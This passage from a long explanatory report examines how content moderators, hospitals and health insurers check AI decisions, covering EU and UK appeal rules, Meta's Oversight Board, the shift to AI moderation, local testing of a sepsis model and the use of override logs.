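Suppose an auditor rechecks 50 posts a week, so three disagreements put a moderator below the target. If she normally agrees with auditors on 98 percent of posts, and disagreements are independent of one another, she will miss the target in about 8 percent of weeks. If she starts following her own judgment on another three posts in every 100, because she believes the auditors misunderstand a local slur, her agreement falls to 95 percent and she misses the target in about 46 percent of weeks, even if she is right about the slur every time. In the decision rule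 from earlier, the score has raised W, which is what a moderator personally loses when others judge her override to be wrong.

Platforms have a good reason to keep such scores, because without them, whether the charity's photo stays up could depend on who reviews it. The problem arises when platforms use the same score to judge consistency and to decide whose job is at risk, without giving moderators a separate way to say that the rule or the auditor is wrong. If auditors also see the classifier's output before they decide, the score will partly measure agreement with the AI.

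Moderators have little time to form their own view of each item. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) put Facebook's reviewers at about 15,000 and their workload at about three million items a day. If every reviewer worked an eight-hour shift each day without breaks, each would handle 200 items and have 2 minutes 24 seconds for each one. The actual average time must have been shorter, since not everyone works every day. Two minutes is very little time to judge a sarcastic post about a local election, though it is plenty for a pornographic photo.

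Moderators have much the same material in front of them as the classifier, so their main advantage over it is probably their knowledge of a language and a place. Slovak posts show what can happen when that knowledge is missing. digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, took posts that it considered hateful to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in the EU. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, records that the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84 percent of the digiQ cases it could review. digiQ chose which posts to dispute, so this is not the platforms' error rate in Slovak. Most of the hate speech had either escaped the automated filters or not been assessed by the platforms at all, and moderators can't correct decisions on posts that nobody shows them.

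### What EU law requires of appeals and moderators

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a platform's decision to remove or restrict a post or suspend an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

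The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving those decisions to software alone. Recital 58 of the act calls for human review where a platform uses automated means. This counts against the reading that one employee could satisfy the requirement by supervising software that answers thousands of complaints a day. However, recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties themselves.

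Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not apply to the first decision about a post, which software may make alone. It also lets the moderator who removed a post decide the complaint about it, although the US rule on employers' health plans forbids the person who denied a claim from deciding the appeal. Article 20 does not regulate moderators' pay, their targets or how much time they get.

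Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. The article sets no minimum, so a platform with only two Slovak-speaking moderators can comply by reporting them. The disclosure can still embarrass a platform if it shows that almost none of its moderators read a language used by millions of its users.

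The first transparency reports to use the European Commission's common templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms studied. The paper also describes earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their entries in the database recorded decisions that were not fully automated. An outsider could not tell from those records how often a person had taken part.

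### Ofcom's approach in the UK

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Its codes of practice on illegal content took effect in March 2025. They recommend that large or riskier services set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, train their moderators, and employ enough of them, taking into account the languages that UK users need. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the matching duties in the act. A company may instead use other measures if it can show that they meet those duties.

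Setting the two targets together is sensible, because a moderator with only a speed target can meet it by agreeing with the software. But the company chooses the targets itself. Users must be able to appeal, though the codes, unlike Article 20, do not require a person to help decide appeals. The UK also has no equivalent of the EU's certified dispute bodies, and Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints. A British user whose appeal fails therefore has few options besides going to court, unless the post was on one of Meta's platforms.

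### Outside bodies with independence but little power

Unlike Article 20, Article 21 of the DSA includes a rule on independence. A national regulator may certify a dispute body only if the body is independent of platforms and users, including financially, and has the necessary expertise. Its members' pay must not depend on the outcome of a case. Platforms must engage with the body in good faith, but its decisions do not bind them.

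| Who decides | Expertise | Standing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line moderator | Training in the platform's rules; language skills vary | Decides posts in her queue; no authority over the rules or the classifier | Works for the platform or its contractor; auditors may score her decisions |
| Staff who handle EU complaints (Article 20) | "Appropriately qualified" | Can reverse a decision on a post or account | No requirement |
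| EU dispute body (Article 21) | A condition of certification | Can only recommend | Independent of both sides; pay not tied to the outcome |
| Oversight Board | Outside experts, including lawyers and journalists | Binding on individual posts; recommendations on policy are optional | Paid through a trust that Meta funds |

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports nine certified dispute bodies in eight EU countries. Platforms pay for the procedure, and users usually pay nothing. This makes the system accessible, but it may also encourage bodies to side with users, since a body known for this will probably attract more cases and fees. The rule on members' pay doesn't remove that incentive.

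Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. The grant does not appear to have made the centre favour Meta. It overturned 55 percent of the Facebook removals it reviewed and 47 percent of those on Instagram, compared with 49 percent on TikTok.

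In the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It judges whether a platform applied its own policies correctly. These are its results for the cases in which it could examine the content:

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a reported post | Over 2,100 | 63% |
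| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | About 2,900 | 59% |

As with appeals against insurers, none of these percentages is an overall error rate.

The centre made another 7,378 decisions by default, without seeing the content. It may decide in the user's favour if a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, though it can sometimes use the link instead if the platform left a reported post up. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram. In some cases, platforms claimed they could not find the content.

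Counting default decisions as overturned would raise the centre's overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases. A default decision also does little for the user because it is not binding. The platform loses the case and pays the fee, but it can keep the account suspended.

Platforms differ widely in how often they follow the recommendations of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder and colleagues report that platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9 percent of cases, with TikTok near 90 percent and Meta's platforms around 13 percent. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so there was nothing to change. By a narrower measure, complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta. Eder and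 Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so both organisations would benefit if platforms took dispute settlement more seriously.

By the end of August 2025, Meta had implemented around 100 Appeals Centre Europe decisions that went against it, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. That was about half of the adverse decisions Meta had responded to. The share excludes decisions Meta had not answered. In a newer report, the centre says it issued more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by digiQ and two other civil-society groups. About two-thirds went against the platforms, and the centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

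The prospect of an outside decision can still make a platform reconsider. At User Rights, 35.8 percent of completed cases ended early because the platform corrected its decision after receiving the complaint. Users may otherwise wait months. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide, and Meta then has to act. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got the photo back in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a work of art, but a post about next week's election would be restored too late to inform voters.

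Platforms' own appeal systems reverse far more moderation decisions than Appeals Centre Europe does. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, cites European Commission figures from February 2026 showing that EU users had contested 165 million decisions within the platforms, which reversed about 30 percent, or nearly 50 million. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 after review in a year. The platforms' total doesn't show how many of the successful appeals a person considered.

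### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much more standing than a dispute body. Meta's charter for the Board commits the company to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The trustees who administer the Board may not remove a member because of a decision about content. Few reviewers in hospitals or insurance companies have such explicit protection. But the Board decides at most a few dozen cases a year, so its influence on automated enforcement depends mainly on its recommendations, which Meta may decline.

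The Oversight Board took up automation in one of its first cases. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, even though Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. In January 2021 the Board asked Meta to tell users when automation had removed their post, and to let them appeal to a person when software found a breach of the nudity rule. It also asked Meta to check a representative sample of automated removals and learn from the errors. This check resembles a bank's outcomes analysis and goes well beyond the one user's case.

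More than five years later, the Board again asked Meta to be open about automation. In a June 2026 decision, it upheld the permanent ban of an account that had threatened a journalist, but urged Meta to disclose when AI plays a part in moderation decisions, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*.

The Oversight Board also overturns decisions to leave content up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), it ruled that Meta should have removed a fake video of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. According to Engadget, Meta left the reported video up partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it. An ordinary user's report evidently carried less weight. The Board recommended that Meta prioritise reviewing reported content that is likely to be AI-generated.

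According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. It had committed to implementing 80 percent of them or "exploring the feasibility" of doing so. Because that figure combines both kinds of commitment, it can't show how often the Board changed how Meta's software works.

### Replacing moderators with AI

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses.

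Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Large language models have already replaced about half of its human review requests, according to the Financial Times, as reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta plans to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026.

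The companies justify their use of AI partly by its accuracy. Meta (2026) wrote that in early tests its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also reported that the systems had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. This could help users who write in languages for which a platform employs almost nobody, although a system that covers a language may not understand its slurs and jokes.

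Meta claims that its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations across content policies, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If moderators got 100 posts in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. This is a real but modest improvement, and it comes from Meta's own tests. The tests also compare the models with moderators under existing conditions, so they can't show how the models would compare with people who had more time per post and the freedom to question an auditor.

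An employee quoted in the same report said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout has too little oversight for its speed. The Financial Times reported that Meta expects to save billions a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

Published error rates don't yet clearly show that moderation has become worse. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June. TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. Each company measures its own errors, so the figures can't show which platform moderates better. They also exclude violating posts that stayed up, the kind on which Appeals Centre Europe most often disagreed with the platforms.

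Automation changes both how common errors are and how they spread. A moderator who misreads a rule gets a few hundred posts wrong before an auditor notices, whereas a faulty update affects every user at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed.

The other argument for AI is that it spares people from seeing terrible things. Ouazar listed child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and animal abuse among the material she had to review. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a class action by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. This is a strong reason to automate the removal of copies of a known execution video, where human judgment adds almost nothing, but a weak reason to automate decisions about satire or political insults. Such posts seldom traumatise anyone,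 and judging them often takes local knowledge.

Meta says it will keep people for the hardest decisions and for training and evaluating the AI. A small group of expert employees could have more influence over the software than moderators employed by contractors ever had, because evaluating a model is closer to a validator's job. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to use AI first only where it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. Before deployment, Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. But it also trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so the models may reproduce the reviewers' shared mistakes. As the number of reviewers falls, Meta will also have fewer recent human decisions to learn from as slang and politics change.

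Neither company's announcements say how many people handle appeals. Meta promises that people will make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. It also promises that users can still appeal the removal of a post, but not that a person will decide those appeals. In the EU, Article 20 prohibits deciding appeals by purely automated means. Elsewhere, software may also decide the appeal of a user such as the charity with the photo.

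## What stands in for a bank's validation function in hospitals, insurers and platforms?

Hospitals come closest to having a validation function like a bank's. Many test predictive models on their own patients' records, and they can often learn later whether a prediction was right. Health insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who can ask for test results but seldom specify what counts as a good result. Large platforms check samples of their own decisions and, in the EU, pay outside firms to audit them.

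A hospital, insurer or platform may have bought its AI from a vendor. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to validate a vendor's model as they would their own. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance keeps that principle, but says that a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. It suggests that a bank learn how the product works and how the vendor developed it, then keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

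### What a local test found in a sepsis model

Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the risk is high. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

A common measure for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in health care, calls this far below the performance advertised at the time.

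At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one true case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. A nurse who kept dismissing false alerts could have worked out that most of them were wrong, but she would have had much more trouble finding out how many patients with sepsis had no alert at all.

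One health system's result doesn't show how the model performed elsewhere, which is a good reason for each hospital to run its own test. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive health AI to differences between the patients in the evaluation and the patients hospitals later use the model on.

A model's performance can also change after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use. When researchers split those weeks into four periods, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Testing the model only in its best period would have overstated its overall performance.

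### Testing before the model affects patients

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the output from the staff who treat them. Analysts then compare the predictions with what happened. The trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software two hours after the model needed it.

Hiding the output also matters because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model flags 1,000 patients in a silent trial and 200 of them develop sepsis. After launch it flags another 1,000 similar patients, and early antibiotics prevent half of the cases, so 100 develop sepsis. The share of alerts that appear correct drops from 20 to 10 percent because the alerts worked. An analyst who looked only at the later figure might recommend switching the model off.

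A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, since they never see any. If the model is good, some patients also miss warnings that could have helped them. A hospital therefore has reason to end the trial once it has counted enough cases.

FDA clearance is limited evidence of how software will perform in a particular hospital. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The supporting tests often use stored scans from other hospitals, so they may be a poor guide to how well the software reads images from a rural clinic's older scanner. A hospital can use the manufacturer's tests as part of the case for the model's conceptual soundness, which is one of the three elements of bank validation, but it still has to do the other two, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, itself.

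### How many hospitals test their models

The latest national figures on testing come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 information-technology survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82 percent had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and 74 percent had tested at least some for bias, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients. After launch, 79 percent had evaluated or monitored at least some models.

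Fewer hospitals had tested all or most of their models, and the differences between hospitals were large:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
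| With the market-leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| With another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Healthcare Dive reported on an analysis of the 2023 survey, which found that hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test their models, as were hospitals that developed their own. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86 percent of hospitals in systems, so the gap in testing affects fewer of the independent hospitals' patients than the table suggests.

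Published accounts of these surveys seem to conflict because researchers count testing differently. Healthcare Dive gave figures of 61 percent for accuracy testing and 44 percent for bias testing in 2023, close to the shares of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also counts a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its predictive AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1 percent of hospitals monitored models after launch in 2024, but this appears to be the share that monitored all or most of them.

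Only about 3 percent of hospitals reported that they had tested no models for accuracy, but 15 percent answered "don't know". On bias, 21 percent didn't know. The association asks for the survey to go to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anybody has tested the models, the results of any test have probably had little influence.

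The survey covers whether a hospital tested its models, but not what the hospital found or changed. A hospital that ran one test and ignored an alarming result would still count as having tested. In 2011, bank supervisors treated management's response to a problem as part of the evidence that validation worked.

Hospitals usually divide responsibility for evaluating models among several people or groups. In the 2024 survey, 66 percent named a committee or task force for predictive AI among those accountable, and 60 percent named the heads of divisions or departments. A department head knows how her staff use a model, but she may also have asked the hospital to buy it. A committee with members from outside the department would be more independent, provided it can get a model changed or withdrawn.

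Hospitals also mean different things by "validation". TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI from outside companies, 92 percent said they had evaluated it. Some meant checking that a workflow functioned well, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and safety over time. Only 44 percent of the leaders had a dedicated place to test AI. They cited efficiency and productivity most often as measures of a tool's value, ahead of financial return and clinical outcomes. The sample is small, but it suggests that not every reported evaluation tests whether the outputs are right.

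The 2024 figures also predate much of the AI that hospitals now use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of hospitals in the association's 2025 survey used generative AI. It compares this with 32 percent a year earlier, but the earlier figure seems to cover only AI built into the electronic record. On that narrower measure, the share still nearly doubled, to 61 percent. The paper does not measure testing.

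Generative AI is harder to test the way a bank tests a credit score. Richwine and colleagues report that 34 percent of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries. A summary contains no probability that analysts can compare with later events, and many summaries of the same stay would be acceptable. Someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the full records and decide whether a missing allergy or a wrong dose makes a summary unsafe.

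### Certification, registries and California's bias law

In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. According to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), an organisation has to demonstrate effective data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and safety evaluation, and education and training.

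The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems, published playbooks shortly before the launch to help hospitals meet such standards. More than 150 people helped write them, according to the coalition (2026). The playbooks cover eight subjects, including assessing risks, managing outside suppliers and overseeing an AI system throughout its use.

The certification covers the organisation rather than a particular model, so a certified hospital can still run a poor sepsis model until its monitoring detects the problem. Certification plays a role similar to that of a bank's internal auditors, who under the 2011 guidance check whether validation is effective but do not repeat it.

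The Joint Commission's leaders want the certification to suit small rural clinics as well as large systems. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, reported in August that the first organisation to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system. Hackensack had been refining its AI governance for years. If later applicants resemble it, the certificate will mostly go to hospitals that already tested their models, and the independent hospitals in the table will remain uncertified.

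Radiologists can also use pooled results from many hospitals. Their professional body, the American College of Radiology, runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports and lets a hospital compare its figures with those of others. With thousands of brain bleeds in a registry, radiologists can tell a weak model from bad luck, which they can't do with the 40 that one hospital might see in a year.

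However, a radiologist's report is an imperfect standard for judging an AI if she saw the AI's output before writing it. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 scans and radiologists correct 60 of them. The registry records 60 disagreements and counts the other 40 errors as agreement. If the radiologists become more deferential and correct only 30, the model appears to improve even though it hasn't changed. Biopsy results or later diagnoses would be a better check, but they arrive more slowly and cover fewer patients.

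California's SB 503, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same clinical decision support systems as AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, developers must give their customers documents on the training data and how well it represents different groups, on tests of performance and bias, and on recommended monitoring. Hospitals and other deployers must monitor the system's effects and take steps against identified or reasonably foreseeable problems.

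These documents would help a hospital examine a model's conceptual soundness. If a developer trained a skin-cancer model almost entirely on pale skin, the hospital should be able to find out before using it. But the law's central duty concerns "biased impacts", meaning worse access, care or outcomes because of protected characteristics such as race, sex or age. A model can be dangerous without being biased in this sense, for example if it misses sepsis equally often in every group. SB 503 also requires "reasonable" efforts rather than a particular test, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a small hospital that relied on the developer's documents did enough.

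### What insurance regulators can ask for

The most important question about the conceptual soundness of an insurer's software is what it learned to predict. Many systems learn from past claims. If one in ten refusals by an insurer's doctors were wrong, software that copied their decisions perfectly would predict them with 100 percent accuracy, but one in ten of its refusals would still be wrong.

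Medical data can distort a model's output in a similar way. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used health-care costs to measure patients' needs. Black patients often cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated how much care these patients needed. A validator who checked only whether the model predicted costs well would have missed the fault.

In 2023, the NAIC, the national association of state insurance commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin covers all kinds of state-regulated insurance. It tells insurers to adopt written policies and controls for AI, and reminds them that decisions made using AI must comply with existing law. Regulators may request information about an AI system's development, use, outcomes, validation, testing and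 audits, even if an outside company supplied the system.

This gives an examiner access to any tests the insurer has run, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a particular comparison with patients' outcomes. An insurer could present a careful validation report showing that its software reproduces past decisions, and the examiner would have to notice that this was the wrong test.

The NAIC has since drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and a group of states began piloting it in 2026. Examiners can use its questionnaires to ask insurers how widely they use AI, how they govern that use, which systems carry high risks and what data those systems use. The answers should help regulators choose which insurers to examine more closely. But insurers supply the answers themselves, and checking whether a refusal was medically right would require someone to read the patient's file.

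Some states have gone further by law. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect a reviewer company's automated decision system at any time, and California requires insurers to assess and revise their AI tools periodically to maximise accuracy and reliability. California's rule is the closest of these to a bank's ongoing monitoring. But "accuracy" could mean agreement with the insurer's criteria, with its own doctors or with independent specialists, and these standards may give very different results for the same refusals.

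Insurers also test whether their reviewers apply criteria consistently. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits health plans, expects them to do this at least once a year. Typically, the plan gives several reviewers the same cases and compares their answers. If the plan's criteria allow 12 days of rehabilitation after a hip operation, ten reviewers might all refuse a 13th day to a patient who can't yet climb the stairs to his flat. They would be perfectly consistent even if every independent specialist would have approved the stay.

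None of these measures requires an insurer to check whether a representative sample of its denials was medically right. An external review of an appeal checks this for one patient, but most patients never request one. Workers in self-insured plans generally lack even the indirect protection of a state examiner's questions.

### How platforms check their classifiers

Platforms mostly measure accuracy by having people recheck a sample of decisions. The resulting figures, such as Meta's precision rates, are useful for judging wrongful removals but leave out harmful posts that stayed up.

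Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts out of a million and 900 of the removals are correct, so its precision is 90 percent. If the million posts contained 1,000 that broke the rules, the classifier missed 100. If they contained 5,000, it missed 4,100 with the same precision. The platform has to sample the posts it left up to tell these cases apart. In the second case, only about four in 1,000 of those posts break the rules, so a reliable estimate requires a large sample.

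The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language, because an overall average can hide a serious failure in one language. Suppose 2 percent of a platform's automated decisions concern Slovak posts and 30 percent of those are wrong. If the platform got about 98 percent right in every other language, it could still report 97.6 percent accuracy overall. The reported accuracy also depends on how the platform draws its sample and who decides which answers are correct.

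Article 37 of the act also requires the very large platforms covered by Article 42 to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have proven expertise and technical competence, and must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not do the job for more than ten years in a row. These conditions are stricter than the bank guidance, which never required banks to bring in an outside validator.

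The auditors' standing is weaker than their independence. They can issue a negative opinion and recommend changes, and the platform must respond within a month. The platform can decline a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it has done instead. An auditor can't stop a platform from using a classifier. However, a negative opinion may lead the European Commission to investigate, and the Commission can impose fines.

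The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. They assess whether a platform complies with the act, which includes having a working complaints system and publishing the required error indicators. An auditor may test samples of decisions to judge compliance, but a platform can comply even if its classifier makes many mistakes about satire. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an audit firm some reason to avoid a reputation for harshness even though its fee is fixed in advance.

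### Why outcomes analysis is hard here

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. A hospital can check many medical predictions in a similar way. Sepsis, for example, usually becomes apparent within days. A scan reading is harder to check, because doctors biopsy the lumps that somebody flagged, while a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may appear two years later at another hospital.

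An insurer that refuses care can't see what would have happened if it had paid. Suppose the warehouse worker with the broken hip goes home on day 12 instead of day 20 and falls a week later. He might have fallen anyway. If he recovers well, that doesn't prove eight more days would have been useless, because his daughter may have taken unpaid leave to look after him.

Insurers could learn more by approving a random sample of the requests they would otherwise refuse. Suppose software and doctors agree on 2,000 refusals of rehabilitation, and the insurer approves 200 at random. Within 90 days, 18 percent of the refused patients return to hospital, compared with 12 percent of those approved. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points. The refusals as a group probably did harm, but the insurer still wouldn't know which patients needed the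 care.

Nobody in this experiment would lose care they would otherwise have received. The 200 approvals would cost the insurer $2.8 million at $14,000 a stay, less whatever it saved on hospital readmissions. An insurer is unlikely to volunteer for that, and even less likely to publish a result that could help patients sue. A regulator or a large employer would have more reason to ask for the experiment.

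The result would not settle every dispute either, because a treatment can help a patient and still fall outside what the plan covers. A validator therefore has to know whether the software was meant to predict if a treatment will help the patient or if the plan covers it.

After removing a post, a platform may have no later outcome to check the decision against. If it deletes a joke about a politician, nobody can observe the harm or debate the joke would have caused. The platform has to compare the classifier's decision with the judgment of experienced people. If two such people disagree about one insult in ten, a reported accuracy of 97 percent partly reflects whose answer the platform treated as correct.

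Platforms could also run random trials, for instance by leaving up some borderline posts that the classifier would remove and counting how many users report them. They could hardly do this with terrorist videos or images of child abuse. Even for insults, the number of reports measures how many people were annoyed, which is a poor guide to whether the post broke a rule.

### From an override back to the model

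If somebody tracks and analyses overrides, as the 2011 bank guidance recommended, they can provide some of the evidence that outcomes can't. The earlier example of the insurer's rehabilitation software shows how important it is to pool them.

Of its 10,000 proposed refusals a year, 200 were wrong, all for people who live alone. Assume that 1,000 of the refusals concern such people, that the doctors catch half of these errors, and that they override 2 percent of the refusals for everyone else:

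| Patients | Refusals | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Live with others | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |

Each of the 20 doctors overrides about five refusals a year for people who live alone and nine for everyone else, too few for one doctor to notice a pattern. The pattern is obvious in the pooled log, which shows about 100 overrides a year for people who live alone. If both groups had the same 2 percent override rate, there would be about 20, and chance would rarely take the number above 30.

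A high override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the model or its reviewers are at fault, so the next step is to check whether the overrides were right. If independent specialists support 90 of the 100 overrides, the insurer should revise the model or stop using it for people who live alone. If they support only 20, the doctors may be reacting to something that has little to do with medical need.

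The log is useful only if it records enough about each case. An analyst can't find this pattern if the software stores the doctor's name and the word "overridden" but not the patient's living arrangements. She also needs to know which version of the model produced the proposal, since an update may have introduced or fixed the fault.

Many hospitals seem to lack consistent records of when people override AI outputs. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 84 percent of respondents said their organisations did not capture these overrides consistently. Gaps in the audit trail prevented 76 percent from tracing an input and model version through to the output, any override and what happened next.

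These figures deserve caution because Black Book Research released them in a press release with a firm of AI advisers, which may gain business if hospitals worry about their controls. The release also reports that 75 percent had no routine monitoring of performance after launch, whereas in the hospital association's survey 79 percent said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models at that stage. Both could be true if hospitals check a few models occasionally, but the two surveys describe very different levels of monitoring.

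Hospitals have long used override records to improve simpler software. Their systems warn prescribers about drug interactions, and staff dismiss most of these warnings. Many hospitals have identified the warnings that almost everybody dismisses and switched them off or narrowed them. This is easier with a fixed rule than with a learned model, because a pharmacist can read the rule and change the part that causes the problem. If a vendor's model has the same problem, the hospital may only be able to raise the alert threshold or ask the vendor for a new version.

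There are few public examples of override logs leading to the revision of a learned model. Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, after outside researchers published tests of the earlier one and it was criticized. Nurses and doctors had already been dismissing the earlier model's alerts for years. Epic advised hospitals to train the revised model on their own patients' data before using it.

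Platforms probably have the largest override logs, since every successful appeal reverses a recorded decision. Because Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, a correction can influence later versions without anybody studying the log. This works only if the correction reaches the part of the system that made the mistake, and the corrections from successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon did not.

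Instagram's breast-cancer posts are a better example. After the Oversight Board took up the wrongly removed Brazilian post, Meta improved the software's ability to recognise text about breast cancer in images. The Board later reported that, in one month of 2023, the change had sent human reviewers thousands of posts that the software would previously have removed. One overturned decision affected many later posts, but only because an outside body with unusual standing had asked Meta to do more than restore the post.

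As in the Polish job centres, a log with few overrides is not evidence of a good model. To find a model's faults, an organisation also needs someone who hasn't seen the AI's answers to judge cases in which reviewers agreed with them.

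## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

An override rate counts how often reviewers disagree with an AI, whether or not they are right. Two reviewers can have the same rate while one removes errors and the other adds them. To find out how many overrides were justified, an organisation has to know the right answer in at least some cases. It can plant errors in the reviewers' queue, have a second person judge a random sample blind, or wait to see what happens to the people affected, such as patients or borrowers.

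### Equal override rates, opposite results

Consider outputs with only two possible answers, such as "approve" and "refuse". Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. As shares of all outputs:

- overrides = ec + (1 − e)f
- errors left after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

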